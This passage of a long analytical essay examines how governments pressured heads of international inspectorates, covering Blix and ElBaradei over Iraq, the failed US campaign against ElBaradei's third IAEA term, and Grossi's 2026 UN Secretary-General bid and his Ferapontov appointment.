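The earliest reported attempt to gather material against Blix came before he had carried out any inspections as head of UNMOVIC. In April 2002 Walter Pincus and Colum Lynch reported in the Washington Post that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, had asked the CIA to examine Blix's record at the IAEA. The CIA found that Blix had inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites as fully as his powers allowed. One former official said Wolfowitz "hit the ceiling" at this result, while another said he had not reacted angrily. The officials were anonymous, so the report is better evidence that an inquiry took place than of Wolfowitz's motive for it.

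Vice President Dick Cheney was publicly hostile to the inspections. In a speech in August 2002, he said that the return of inspectors would provide no assurance that Iraq was complying. On 16 March 2003, three days before the war, he said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated Iraq. The IAEA had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991, as had every intelligence agency, including those of the United States.

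Cheney's private warning is known only from the recollections of the two men who received it. Blix, in *Disarming Iraq* (2004), and ElBaradei, in *The Age of Deception* (2011), both describe a White House meeting in October 2002 at which Cheney told them that the United States was ready to discredit the inspections if necessary. Blix took this to mean that Washington would call the inspectors useless if they did not soon find weapons. The two accounts agree, but they are not fully independent because ElBaradei published his after Blix's book. Cheney's public statements make the story plausible.

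The evidence of hostile press briefing is weaker. In June 2003 Blix told the Guardian that detractors in Washington, whom he did not name, had planted "nasty things" about him in the press. American officials did complain openly that he had played down an Iraqi drone in his 7 March briefing to the Security Council. But he had told the Council that inspectors were assessing the range of Iraq's remotely piloted aircraft, and had offered members a long working document that described the drone.

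The best-documented eavesdropping targeted the Council's votes. On 2 March 2003 the Observer published a memo in which an official at the US National Security Agency asked for British help monitoring the delegations of undecided Council members. Katharine Gun, a translator at Britain's signals intelligence agency, admitted leaking it. Prosecutors charged her but dropped the case in February 2004. The day after they dropped it, Clare Short, a former British cabinet minister, said she had read transcripts of Annan's conversations from the run-up to the war.

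Blix told the Guardian that month that he suspected his home and office had been bugged, but he had no proof. He also recalled an American official showing him photographs that he said could only have come from inside UNMOVIC. If he was right, the United States had a source on his staff or access to his files, though neither would have allowed it to change what he told the Council. ElBaradei's calls were reportedly intercepted later, during the dispute over his third term.

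### Why the findings stood

Neither head withdrew or softened a finding under this pressure, and the way the two inspectorates worked made it harder to force them to.

Blix told the Council that all his staff "serve the United Nations and report to no one else". That had not been true under his predecessors at UNSCOM, where many inspectors were on loan from governments that still paid them. A former American intelligence officer told Hersh that in the late 1990s at least one member of the UN team had passed dozens of unverifiable reports to British intelligence, which wanted to place them in newspapers. The claim is anonymous, but it shows the kind of suspicion UNSCOM faced. UNMOVIC also got its money from Iraqi oil sales under UN control, so the United States could not threaten to withhold dues, as it had with the OPCW under Bustani.

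Dividing the work between two organisations also helped. ElBaradei could reach a firm conclusion on nuclear weapons while Blix still had unresolved questions about anthrax and nerve gas. If one head had presented a single report, Washington could have pressed for an overall verdict in which doubts about chemical and biological weapons obscured the clear result on nuclear ones. Instead, anyone who wanted to dismiss the inspections had to discredit two heads with separate staffs and evidence.

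Publicity may have mattered most. Both men spoke in open Council meetings, and their texts were available at once. Blix said that governments had sources that inspectors lacked, but that inspectors could base their reports only on evidence they could examine themselves and "present publicly". Publicity made it difficult for a government to rewrite a finding in private and allowed outsiders to check the reasoning. No official in Washington or London disputed that the Niger documents were forged, and Powell told an interviewer only that "if that issue is resolved, that issue is resolved".

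Their personal circumstances also made Blix and ElBaradei hard to threaten. Blix was 74 and left UNMOVIC at the end of June 2003, so he had little need of another term or job. ElBaradei had almost three years left at the IAEA, and came under pressure later.

### The result

The inspectors' findings did not prevent the war. On 17 March the United States, Britain and Spain gave up seeking a further resolution, which they had little prospect of passing. On 19 March, after the inspectors had left Iraq, Blix presented the Council with a draft list of the country's remaining disarmament tasks, as he recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (Blix, 2003). The invasion began the same day. The inspectors' reports probably made it easier for undecided members to withhold their votes, but the United States did not need those votes to invade.

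The Iraq Survey Group's findings supported ElBaradei. In its 2004 *Nuclear* volume, the group concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and it found no evidence of concerted efforts to restart it. The IAEA had found no such evidence in 237 inspections at 148 places before inspections stopped, though ElBaradei acknowledged that he had not had time to complete the review. On biological weapons, the group found that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992. UNMOVIC had already discredited the main source for the claims about the mobile plants, an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, by February 2003, according to a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq’s missing WMD, written at the time*.

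The Iraq Survey Group also judged that Saddam wanted to recreate his weapons capability once sanctions ended, which gave supporters of the war an argument. This suggests that inspections would have had to continue for many years, as the Council's resolutions already required, but it does not support the claim that Iraq had the weapons in 2003.

Blix's role is harder to judge. One can argue that his caution helped neither side. The United States could quote his phrase about "genuine acceptance" in support of its case, and many people took his lists of missing bombs and anthrax as an estimate of what Iraq still had. Yet he would not declare Iraq in breach, as Washington wanted, or say in March that he doubted the weapons existed, which might have helped the governments trying to stop the war. On this view, a bolder head would have told the Council that after months of searching, including at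 sites intelligence agencies had recommended, there was most likely little to find.

In Blix's defence, he did not know that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons. Even with control of the country and access to captured officials and documents, the Iraq Survey Group took more than a year to finish its report. A few thousand litres of anthrax are far easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant, which leaves traces in air and water and needs a large industry to support it. ElBaradei also started from a stronger position, because the IAEA had concluded by 1998 that it had neutralised Iraq's nuclear programme, whereas Blix inherited a long list of unresolved questions.

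The rules Blix worked under made the problem worse. The WMD Commission criticised American analysts for having "shifted the burden of proof" by demanding evidence that Iraq did not have banned weapons. The Security Council's resolutions deliberately placed that burden on Iraq, requiring it to show that it had destroyed the weapons it once possessed. Iraq had destroyed many of them in secret in 1991 and had not kept, or at least did not produce, adequate records. Blix could therefore accurately report weapons as "unaccounted for", as the Council had asked him to do. But governments deciding whether to go to war needed to know whether the weapons still existed, and Blix could have told them more plainly that the missing quantities were weak evidence of this. He did so on 14 February, nine days after Powell had quoted him.

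## The campaign against a third term for ElBaradei

ElBaradei's second term at the IAEA ran until 30 November 2005. In September 2004, eighteen months after he had contradicted the American case on Iraq, he offered to serve a third. The Board gave other candidates until 31 December to come forward and aimed to choose by June. The United States could block him without a dismissal if 11 other members of the 35-seat Board joined it in voting against him, which would deny him a two-thirds majority. The IAEA (2005) announced that nominations would reopen if that happened. Diplomats cited in AFP's *ElBaradei Re-Elected By Consensus As UN Nuclear Chief* (2005) said that by June 2005 none of the other 34 members supported the United States.

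### The two-term rule

Officially, the United States objected to a third term because of a Geneva Group policy that heads of UN bodies should serve no more than two terms, and not because of Iraq or Iran. The Geneva Group was an informal group of the UN system's largest donors, and its policy did not bind the IAEA. A Western official familiar with the American position said in AFP's *UN nuclear chief seeking third term as new IAEA board meets* (2004) that Washington thought ElBaradei had done "a very good job" and that its objection was "simply a matter of principle and good governance". Two days later, in an interview published as the State Department's *US Secretary of State Colin Powell on Iraq and Iran* (2004), Powell called the limit "a good, useful rule" but admitted that organisations had ignored it "more often than not".

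A two-term limit has merits, because a head who cannot be reappointed has less reason to court votes. There is also some evidence that the United States believed in the principle, since it was among those asking for a limit in 2009, when ElBaradei was already leaving. But Amano still received a third term.

Other donors did not treat the rule as binding. Japan belonged to the Geneva Group, but its ambassador, Yukio Takasu, told reporters in September 2004 that "of course" members could make an exception. In the *State Dept. Daily Press Briefing for Dec. 13* (2004), the American spokesman Richard Boucher said that Britain co-chaired the group, but Britain also declined to oppose ElBaradei.

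### The complaint about Iran

Iran had hidden sensitive nuclear work for almost two decades before IAEA inspectors began to investigate it in 2003. The United States wanted the Board to find Iran in non-compliance, which would send the case to the Security Council. Pomper reported in *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* that some Western officials were unhappy with ElBaradei because he preferred to call Iran's violations "breaches" and would not say that they should lead to a finding of non-compliance.

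ElBaradei replied that he had said openly that Iran had "cheated", and that whether to go to the Security Council was "a political assessment" for member states. His reply answers only part of the complaint. The decision was the Board's, but a head who avoids the word "non-compliance" makes it easier for the Board to postpone that decision. Still, ElBaradei had not withheld the facts. When the Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, it relied on failures he had described in a November 2003 report.

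In September 2004 a senior member of the US delegation, speaking anonymously, also accused ElBaradei of a "serious omission" in his latest report, according to CBS News' *U.S.: Watchdog Mum On Iran Site*. The report did not name Parchin, a military complex where the United States suspected Iran of testing explosives for nuclear weapons, though one paragraph referred vaguely to talks with Iran about equipment with both military and civilian uses. Two outside analysts who had studied satellite images thought Parchin a logical site for such work but called the evidence "ambiguous". The next day ElBaradei said that the agency had no indication of nuclear-related activity there and would keep investigating (RFE/RL, 2004).

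A more serious objection is that ElBaradei argued for policies as well as reporting what inspectors had found. In *Washington Post Interview with Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* (Weymouth, 2005), he urged the United States to join the European talks with Iran or open its own, called talk of military action "very unhelpful", and criticised American interest in new nuclear weapons. In *The Man from Vienna*, a review of ElBaradei's memoir, Reid argues that the IAEA is more useful as a kind of ratings agency than as an advocate. By 2009, according to *Transcript of Director General Mohamed ElBaradei Interview with Lally Weymouth* (Weymouth, 2009), many former Bush officials, and non-proliferation experts of various political backgrounds, were saying that ElBaradei had played down Iran's ambitions in order to prevent an American attack.

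ElBaradei defended himself by pointing to results. He told Weymouth in 2005 that Iran had been "a black box" eighteen months earlier, but that the agency now had a fairly good picture of the programme and Iran had frozen the facilities that could produce material for a bomb. A government could accept all this and still prefer a head who kept to the findings, and it could have said so publicly and voted for someone else.

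### The intercepts

Linzer (2004) reported in *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* that the American government had dozens of intercepts of ElBaradei's telephone calls with Iranian diplomats, and that officials were searching them for grounds to oust him. Three officials who had read the intercepts said they contained no evidence of nefarious conduct. Some in the administration thought the calls showed bias, because ElBaradei had tried to help Iran through a diplomatic crisis over its nuclear programme. Others saw only ordinary telephone diplomacy. One official said that some people thought he sounded "way too soft on the Iranians, but that's about it".

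The CIA and Boucher refused to comment. Linzer's sources were anonymous, and some may have wanted to discredit a campaign that divided the administration. But their account is fairly credible, because they were American officials describing something that embarrassed their own government, and what they said about the calls favoured ElBaradei, whom it wanted to replace.

An inspectorate head has to talk privately with inspected governments to get access and documents, and may well sound more accommodating on the telephone than in a report. Surveillance can therefore give a hostile government remarks to quote even when the head has done nothing wrong, and it may also make the inspected government more guarded. The IAEA's spokesman, Mark Gwozdecky, said the agency had always assumed "that this kind of thing goes on".

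In the weeks before Linzer's article, unnamed American officials had also accused ElBaradei of concealing damning details about Iran from the Board. They offered no evidence. Other officials told Linzer that these accusations were part of an orchestrated campaign, and one said the plan was to "keep the spotlight on ElBaradei and raise the heat".

### The search for a rival

The State Department had been looking for a challenger for several months. Its first choice, Australian foreign minister Alexander Downer, confirmed on 15 December that he had declined. "I enjoy what I'm doing," he said, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *Minister turns down IAEA job offer* (2004). The department had also considered two South Korean officials and Sergio Duarte, a Brazilian disarmament expert, but the IAEA was investigating suspect nuclear work in South Korea and Brazil. Two Japanese diplomats, one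 of them Takasu, also seem to have refused.

An American policymaker told Linzer, "You can't beat somebody with nobody, but we're going to try to disprove that." The deadline passed with ElBaradei as the only candidate. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Rating ElBaradei* (2005), diplomats told the Associated Press in January that Washington had a new candidate in reserve, whom it would present if enough Board members backed a vote of no confidence. No such candidate appeared. A Western diplomat told Pomper the difficulty was a "chicken or egg problem". Governments would not support a challenger who had not come forward, and nobody would come forward without support.

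The United States approached 15 countries, including Britain, Canada and Australia, and all of them refused to help, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *ElBaradei to get Third Term*. "Everyone turned us down, even the Brits," said an American official. Most allies saw the campaign as retaliation for ElBaradei's doubts about American intelligence on Iraq and his caution on Iran, according to further extracts in The Washington Note's *Bolton's Wrath*.

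The administration was also divided. Bolton, still the under secretary of state for arms control, led the effort, but he and Powell disagreed over whether the United States should use its diplomatic influence on this rather than on getting the Board to be tougher with Iran. According to Pomper's *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term*, Lawrence Wilkerson, Powell's former chief of staff, told Senate investigators examining Bolton's nomination as ambassador to the UN in May 2005 that Bolton had gone "out of his way to bad-mouth" ElBaradei. The majority of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee defended Bolton in *The Nomination of John R. Bolton to Be U.S. Representative* (2005). One allegation was that he had kept information from senior colleagues, including some about the lack of foreign support for removing ElBaradei. The majority called it unsubstantiated, but added that nobody had investigated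 it.

### Washington gives way

By early June 2005 Bolton was leaving the State Department. Lewis (2005) reports in *Washington Wavers on ElBaradei* that European officials at talks in London urged the Americans to settle the dispute because it was causing friction when they needed unity on Iran. American officials said they would drop their objections on certain conditions, "namely, get tougher on Iran". Lewis, a non-proliferation specialist, dismissed the conditions as spin because they were too vague to carry out and the United States had no way to insist on them. One American official admitted that ElBaradei was "going to win either way".

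Condoleezza Rice, who had succeeded Powell, met ElBaradei in Washington on 9 June for about half an hour, part of it alone. Her spokesman said afterwards, in the *State Dept. Daily Press Briefing June 9, 2005* (2005), that the two-term rule remained "an important principle" but the United States would join a consensus in favour of ElBaradei. On 13 June the Board reappointed him without dissent, after Japan held up the decision for about six hours over its place on the agenda.

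When reporters asked ElBaradei whether there had been a deal, he replied, "We did not discuss my election," according to a transcript published by the IAEA. Dawn's *ElBaradei reappointed head of IAEA* quoted a Western diplomat as saying that Washington had backed him in exchange for what it "hopes" would be a tougher stance on Iran, which implies that it had no firm promise. ElBaradei said he would report to the Board the next day that Iran had kept its commitment to suspend work on nuclear fuel but still had to give the agency information about its centrifuges. This suggests that he had not agreed to be harsher, although one report cannot rule out a private understanding.

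The conference approved the appointment on 26 September. In October ElBaradei and the IAEA shared the Nobel Peace Prize. The prize came too late to explain his reappointment, although he had been among the favourites to win it the year before.

### Why Bustani fell and ElBaradei did not

Linzer reported that the Americans were trying to repeat the strategy that had worked against Bustani in 2002. The two campaigns differed in several ways, some of which should have made ElBaradei the easier target.

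| Factor | Bustani, 2002 | ElBaradei, 2004–05 | Who was better protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the United States sought | Dismissal, with three years of his term left | Refusal of another term | Bustani |
| Votes it needed | Two-thirds of votes cast in the conference (37 of 55) | Just over a third of the Board (12 of 35) | Bustani |
| Rival candidate | None before the vote | None | Neither |
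| Threat to funds | Reported threat to withhold dues | No comparable threat reported | ElBaradei |
| Allies | All but one EU member voted for dismissal | All 15 countries approached refused | ElBaradei |
| Public standing | Little known, and criticised as a manager | World figure, proved right on Iraq | ElBaradei |

The voting rules and the law cannot explain why the United States succeeded in removing Bustani but failed to block ElBaradei, because both made blocking ElBaradei easier. The United States needed 36 other governments to dismiss Bustani and got 47, while it needed only 11 to block ElBaradei and got none. Dismissing Bustani was also unlawful, while refusing ElBaradei another term would have been lawful. The rules still mattered, because so few votes were needed to block a reappointment that a somewhat less isolated United States could have won.

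The lack of a rival was probably more a result of ElBaradei's support than a reason he kept his post. The OPCW's members dismissed Bustani without knowing who would follow him, and the IAEA's Board could likewise have rejected ElBaradei before looking for a successor. But governments with no strong complaint against him had little reason to replace him with someone they did not know.

Comparing the Bustani and ElBaradei cases does not separate the effects of money, allied support and public standing, because all three favoured ElBaradei more than Bustani. The Iraq war contributed to at least two of these differences by making allies suspicious of American motives and making ElBaradei famous for having been right. The reasons that allies gave at the time suggest that Iraq and the talks with Iran mattered most to them. However, public explanations are not fully reliable, since governments that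 voted against Bustani out of fear for the OPCW's budget did not always say so.

The United States paid about a quarter of the IAEA's budget, which Pomper named as a possible source of leverage. But a threat to withhold the money would have been less convincing because Washington needed the agency's work. It wanted more inspections in Iran, and the agency was checking the suspension on which the European talks depended.

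The length of the campaigns may also have mattered. The vote against Bustani took place less than eight weeks after the United States asked him directly to resign, while the campaign against ElBaradei lasted about nine months, which gave opponents time to organise and officials time to leak. John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation until June 2004, told Linzer that campaigns other countries saw as "spiteful" had made it harder for the United States to win support even when its concerns were legitimate. If he was right, the success against Bustani may have contributed to the failure against ElBaradei.

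### The problem with renewable terms

An inspectorate head who can be reappointed has a reason to please the states that vote on the reappointment. The IAEA's voting rule makes it safer for the head to offend one powerful state than to offend a large group of states.

ElBaradei's resistance to the United States is weaker evidence of independence than it appears. He favoured negotiation with Iran, and so did Britain, France, Germany and many developing countries, whose votes he needed. He probably held that view sincerely, but a head who wanted only to be reappointed might have taken the same position. His findings on Iraq are better evidence, because investigators with far greater access later confirmed them.

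The prospect of a vote can also disrupt how an inspectorate runs. Diplomats told Pomper that uncertainty about ElBaradei's future had delayed the choice of a new deputy for inspections. About half a dozen people reportedly wanted the post, including a Canadian, an Australian and a Frenchman. Choosing one could have disappointed other governments shortly before they voted on ElBaradei. He put off the decision, and the outgoing deputy repeatedly extended his stay, but there is no evidence that ElBaradei traded the post for votes. The job went to Olli Heinonen, a senior inspector already at the agency.

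Limiting heads to a single term would remove their reason to court votes, but also the reward of reappointment for good work. Members would also lose their simplest lawful way to replace an honest but ineffective head. A long term might leave them with a poor choice for years, while a short one would often remove experienced leaders in the middle of difficult investigations. ElBaradei said he wanted to stay partly to resolve the Iranian case and to fully investigate the smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan.

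A two-term limit like the OPCW's is a compromise. If the IAEA had adopted one before 2001, ElBaradei would have had no further term to gain or lose when he reported on Iraq in 2003, but he would also have had to leave in 2005, as the United States wanted.

Heads who no longer need votes are freer to report unwelcome facts, but also to promote their own policies. In his memoir, ElBaradei wrote that the Nobel Prize made him feel a greater responsibility to speak out on matters affecting the nuclear non-proliferation regime. A term limit also does not remove every reason to please governments, because a head may want another job afterwards.

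## A serving head who seeks another post

Rafael Grossi's campaign for UN Secretary-General in 2026 gave each permanent member of the Security Council leverage over him, because any one of them can veto his candidacy. To deny him another term as head of the IAEA, a state would need allies on the agency's Board. Some of the five permanent members also have a direct interest in his work, which includes monitoring Iran's nuclear programme and the safety of the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine.

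### The veto and the deadlock

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation. A candidate needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto. Members first test support in secret straw polls, in which they "encourage" or "discourage" each candidate or express no opinion. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The Process for Selecting the Secretary General of the United Nations* (2025) traces the practice to the 1981 contest, which was still deadlocked after 16 rounds of voting. The Council's president, Olara Otunnu of Uganda, asked the two candidates to step aside and sounded out members informally about others. Otunnu was a candidate in 2026.

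In some polls the permanent members use red ballots, so a candidate learns how many of the five are opposed but not which ones. In the first such poll of this race, on 16 October, two of them discouraged Grossi, according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026). On 30 November three did. The leading candidates' results in that poll, the Council's tenth, were:

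| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Discouraging votes from permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grossi was two votes short of the required nine, even without a veto. Ten days earlier, Goldberg had counted him among three real contenders in *A New Twist in the Race for UN Secretary-General* (2026). On 4 December, ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that the Council was still deadlocked less than four weeks before António Guterres was due to leave office, and that most diplomats were now focused on Grynspan and Nusseibeh. Grossi had not withdrawn, and straw polls are not binding.

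Since Russia and China are only two of the five, at least one of the three Western permanent members must have discouraged Grossi on 30 November. The totals do not otherwise identify who opposes him. A candidate in that position has a reason to avoid offending any of the five, but they disagree about Iran and Ukraine, so he cannot please them all and is often safest saying less. In PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026), Jean Krasno, a political scientist who chairs a campaign for a woman Secretary-General, described his dilemma over the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Many governments would object if he supported the war, but he might lose American support if he opposed it. She said his call for restraint in early March had been the right thing to say.

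### What the rules require

In September 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Revitalization of the work of the General Assembly* (2025) asked candidates who hold posts in the UN system to "consider suspending their work" during the campaign, to avoid conflicts of interest and unfair advantages. The presidents of the Assembly and the Security Council repeated the request in the United Nations' *Letter dated 25 November 2025 from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), which opened the race. Argentina nominated Grossi the next day.

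Grossi told PassBlue that the text obliged him only to consider the matter. He said he had considered it seriously and had told the Board that his responsibilities required him to continue. On a literal reading, he complied. He also said he would pay for his campaign himself. Sam Daws, a former UN official, pointed out that the IAEA is only a "related organization" of the UN, but later commented under the article that the request probably still applied to its head. A former senior UN official said that the Security Council had cut the draft letter considerably but kept this request, and that all 15 members had to agree to the text. Those governments evidently saw a problem, but they did not make the request a requirement.

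The IAEA has had stricter language of its own. An early resolution of its conference allowed staff to vote but barred them from "any other political activity", according to the IAEA. *The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975) applied the same ban to both staff and the Director General. The Board approved revised regulations in 2002, according to *The Staff Regulations of the Agency*. Even under the old wording, people could have debated whether seeking an international post counted as political activity. The argument over Grossi has centred on the UN's request rather than the agency's own regulations.

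UN practice is inconsistent too. In a circular, the United Nations (2006) told staff that they could not be candidates for political office, yet a serving under-secretary-general ran for secretary-general that year. Verfassungsblog's *Campaigning From Within* (2026), by Noam Morris and Ashley Stanley-Ryan, notes that UN staff may not publicly support or oppose a candidate. A junior official can therefore be disciplined for endorsing a candidate in a race that the official's own chief is free to enter.

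There are even fewer rules on what a head may do after leaving office. In 1946 the General Assembly advised governments not to offer a retiring Secretary-General a government post, at least immediately, if his confidential knowledge could embarrass other members. It also advised the Secretary-General to refuse such a post. The resolution concerned only the Secretary-General and government posts, so it does not cover an inspectorate head who moves to another international organisation.

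### Iran's accusations

Iran's quarrel with Grossi had become severe months before his nomination. On 31 May 2025 he reported to the Board that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s, but that the agency had no credible indications that such a programme was continuing. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

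Iran's foreign ministry accused Grossi of making the IAEA a partner in the war. Kayhan, a hard-line Iranian newspaper, called for his execution as an Israeli agent, and France, Germany and Britain condemned the threats against him. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors who had stayed in the country throughout the fighting left in early July.

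In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps towards the inspectors' return, but Iran renounced the agreement in November after another critical Board resolution. Grossi said in the United Nations' *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER* (2026) that the war of 2026 had delayed the return further. In April 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the sites bombed the previous June, according to Newswav's *UN nuclear chief urges checks of Iran's programme in potential deal* (2026). In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that Iran had not engaged with the questions raised in his 2025 report (IAEA, 2026). Later that month he told journalists that technical work with Iran was about to start and that both sides should assume good faith (UNOG, the UN's office in Geneva, 2026).

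Krasno asked why Grossi had chosen to state already familiar facts shortly before the attacks of June 2025. The Board had largely settled the timing in November 2024, when it asked him for a comprehensive report by the following spring. He could have softened the wording but could hardly have withheld the report. During the fighting he said publicly that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, which undercut the case for the strikes.

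Grossi may already have had the UN post in mind when he wrote the report. He had raised the idea in Buenos Aires in April 2025, according to Al Majalla's *Rafael Grossi*, though he did not announce his candidacy until October, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA chief Grossi announces candidacy for UN secretary-general post* (2025). But the report was not an obvious way to win votes, because Russia and China voted against the resolution that followed it, and he would need both to accept him. No public evidence shows that ambition changed what he wrote.

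His conduct as a candidate also gives Iran's charge little support. In 2026 a PBS interviewer asked what evidence he had of an enrichment plant at a newly declared site in Isfahan. "None," he replied, beyond Iran's own declaration that a facility existed. Iran had granted inspectors access, but the war of June 2025 began before they could get there, so he could not say whether the site held centrifuges or was "an empty hole". Had he wanted to please Washington, he could have made the site sound more alarming.

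Iran also has reasons to keep inspectors away from bombed sites whoever leads the agency, so its refusal to cooperate is poor evidence of bias. But Grossi's candidacy makes the accusation harder to answer, because Iran can now point out that he needs the consent of a government that has bombed the programme he reports on.

### The Ferapontov appointment

On 16 November 2026, two weeks before the tenth straw poll, Grossi sent the Board a note naming Alexey Ferapontov as the next deputy head for nuclear energy. Ferapontov is deputy head of Rostekhnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator. Ukraine imposed sanctions on him in February 2023 for helping Russia try to legitimise its seizure of the Zaporizhzhia plant. Rostekhnadzor has since issued Russian operating licences for three of the plant's six reactors, according to *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and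 EU outcry* (Digges, 2026).

The post was vacant because the IAEA had suspended another Russian, Mikhail Chudakov, in September. He had run the department since 2015 and earlier worked for Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Greenpeace had called for his suspension soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but the agency acted only after an ethics investigation into a book he had published under a pseudonym. The book contained derogatory remarks about women and sexual minorities.

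Andrii Sybiha, Ukraine's foreign minister, called Ferapontov's appointment "categorically unacceptable". He also referred to Grossi's UN campaign and said political considerations should have no place in such decisions, according to ABC News' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026). Grossi answered on 18 November that he was appointing an individual for his technical experience, not a country or a policy. Three days later a Russian diplomat in Vienna said Grossi had approved the appointment and Ferapontov would arrive in early 2027. On 24 November Ukraine demanded that Grossi reverse the appointment, and a European Union spokesman later expressed regret. Grossi repeated his answer to the BBC and noted that a Russian had held the post before.

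The choice fits the custom of giving great powers certain deputy posts, and in the same note Grossi proposed an American for the department of management. He might well have chosen a Russian for nuclear energy even if he had never thought of running for the UN. The department advises countries on nuclear power and does not carry out inspections. But custom does not explain why he chose this particular Russian official, whose agency had licensed reactors at an occupied plant. He could also have waited for the UN race to end before naming someone who would not start until 2027, though that would have left the post without a permanent chief for longer.

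Grossi had a conflict of interest because he was giving a senior post to a Russian official while Russia could veto his candidacy. This does not prove a bargain, and nobody has published evidence that Russia offered its support, or that he sought it, in return for the appointment. Alexander Nikitin, a nuclear expert at the environmental group Bellona, told Digges that some experts suspected "a kind of deal", but this is only opinion. In the straw polls, permanent members' opposition to Grossi rose from two votes to three between mid-October and the end of November, but the ballots do not show how Russia voted.

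The conflict of interest did harm even if there was no bargain. Sybiha had questioned Grossi's independence as well as Ferapontov's, but Grossi's answer defended only Ferapontov's. Ukraine relies on the IAEA's experts at the Zaporizhzhia plant to report on Russia's conduct there. It now has to judge whether Grossi was following an old custom or doing Russia a favour, and it has no means of finding out.

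### Running, taking leave or waiting

There is a reasonable case for letting inspectorate heads run while in office. They know the UN system and have public records that governments can judge. Daws called Grossi "quite a neutral, steady, international civil servant". Kofi Annan was a serving UN official when he became Secretary-General, and a ban would exclude others like him. The hope of promotion can also encourage good work, and able people may be less willing to lead an inspectorate if the job rules out a later post.

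But a serving head has advantages that other candidates lack. Grossi met Russia's foreign minister in Moscow in March 2026, and Ezequiel Jiménez Martínez, a researcher on international law, told PassBlue that Grossi had held several closed-door meetings with Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state. Such meetings are part of an IAEA head's job, and outsiders cannot tell when the discussion moves from nuclear inspections to the candidacy.

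Grynspan, who heads the UN's trade and development agency, took temporary leave when Costa Rica nominated her in March. In PassBlue's *Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race* (2026), she argued that a conflict of interest can arise without misuse of office, for example through official travel, publicity and access to governments. If Grossi had taken leave, someone else would have made the decisions on Ferapontov and Zaporizhzhia. The former UN official who spoke to PassBlue imagined Russia telling Grossi to "back off" after an incident at the plant, and thought an acting head could resist more firmly.

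Morris and Stanley-Ryan, writing in Verfassungsblog, consider leave unrealistic for people at this level, because their work depends on continuous dealings with governments and their absence can harm the organisation. They propose instead that candidates commit to protecting their agency's impartiality, keeping the campaign separate from the job, taking care when airing personal views and, if they lose, discussing with the new Secretary-General whether to stay on. The first three commitments mostly restate duties that heads already have, and outsiders could not easily check whether candidates were keeping them. The fourth suits officials whom the Secretary-General appoints, but the head of the IAEA answers to its Board. Grossi's term runs until December 2027, and he would be less independent if his future at the agency depended on the person who had beaten him.

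Leave has other weaknesses. Grossi's leave would already have lasted more than a year, over a quarter of his term. The Standard's *Who are the candidates running for UN secretary general* reported that Grynspan had stepped back until September, so if she returned on schedule, she was back at work before the Council's most important polls. An acting head may also want the permanent post, as Feruta did when he ran the IAEA in 2019. A deputy standing in for a head who may return has a reason not to overrule him.

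A stricter rule would make heads resign before they run. The World Health Organization already requires this of staff who seek political office, and says it has applied the rule in all circumstances since 2008. Resignation would end the overlap between the two roles and give the inspectorate a successor with full authority, but it might also force an inspectorate to replace its head during a war. Like leave, it would not cover the period before a head declares. Jiménez believes Grossi began planning his campaign in early 2024. If so, neither leave nor resignation at the time of his nomination would have covered the June 2025 report on Iran.

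Only a mandatory wait of perhaps several years after leaving office would deal with that earlier period. A head who could not take the UN post soon after leaving the inspectorate would have much less reason to court the states that control the appointment. The rule would exclude some good candidates, and it would be fair to compensate heads for the jobs they had to refuse. Enforcement would be harder, because the IAEA could write a promise to wait into its head's contract but could not stop the Security Council from recommending a former head who broke it. The five permanent members would have to respect a rule that deprived them of influence, and so far they have agreed only to ask candidates to consider taking leave.

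## Sanctions and other pressure that immunity does not stop

A government can also put pressure on international officials as private people, through their bank accounts, their travel and the companies that serve them. It can do this without any other state's vote, and the officials' legal immunity does little to prevent it. The main example is a court rather than an inspectorate, the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States has imposed sanctions on ICC officials since February 2025 and on the court itself since October 2026, and Russia has prosecuted ICC judges.

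### What immunity covers

Immunity protects officials from arrest, prosecution, lawsuits and other legal process over what they say and do in their work. Members of the IAEA and the OPCW must grant the head and staff the immunities they need to work independently. The Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, gives judges and prosecutors on court business the same protection as ambassadors, and still protects them for their official acts after they leave. These promises bind only the states that made them. The United States and Russia both signed the Rome Statute in 2000, but neither ratified it, and both later renounced it.

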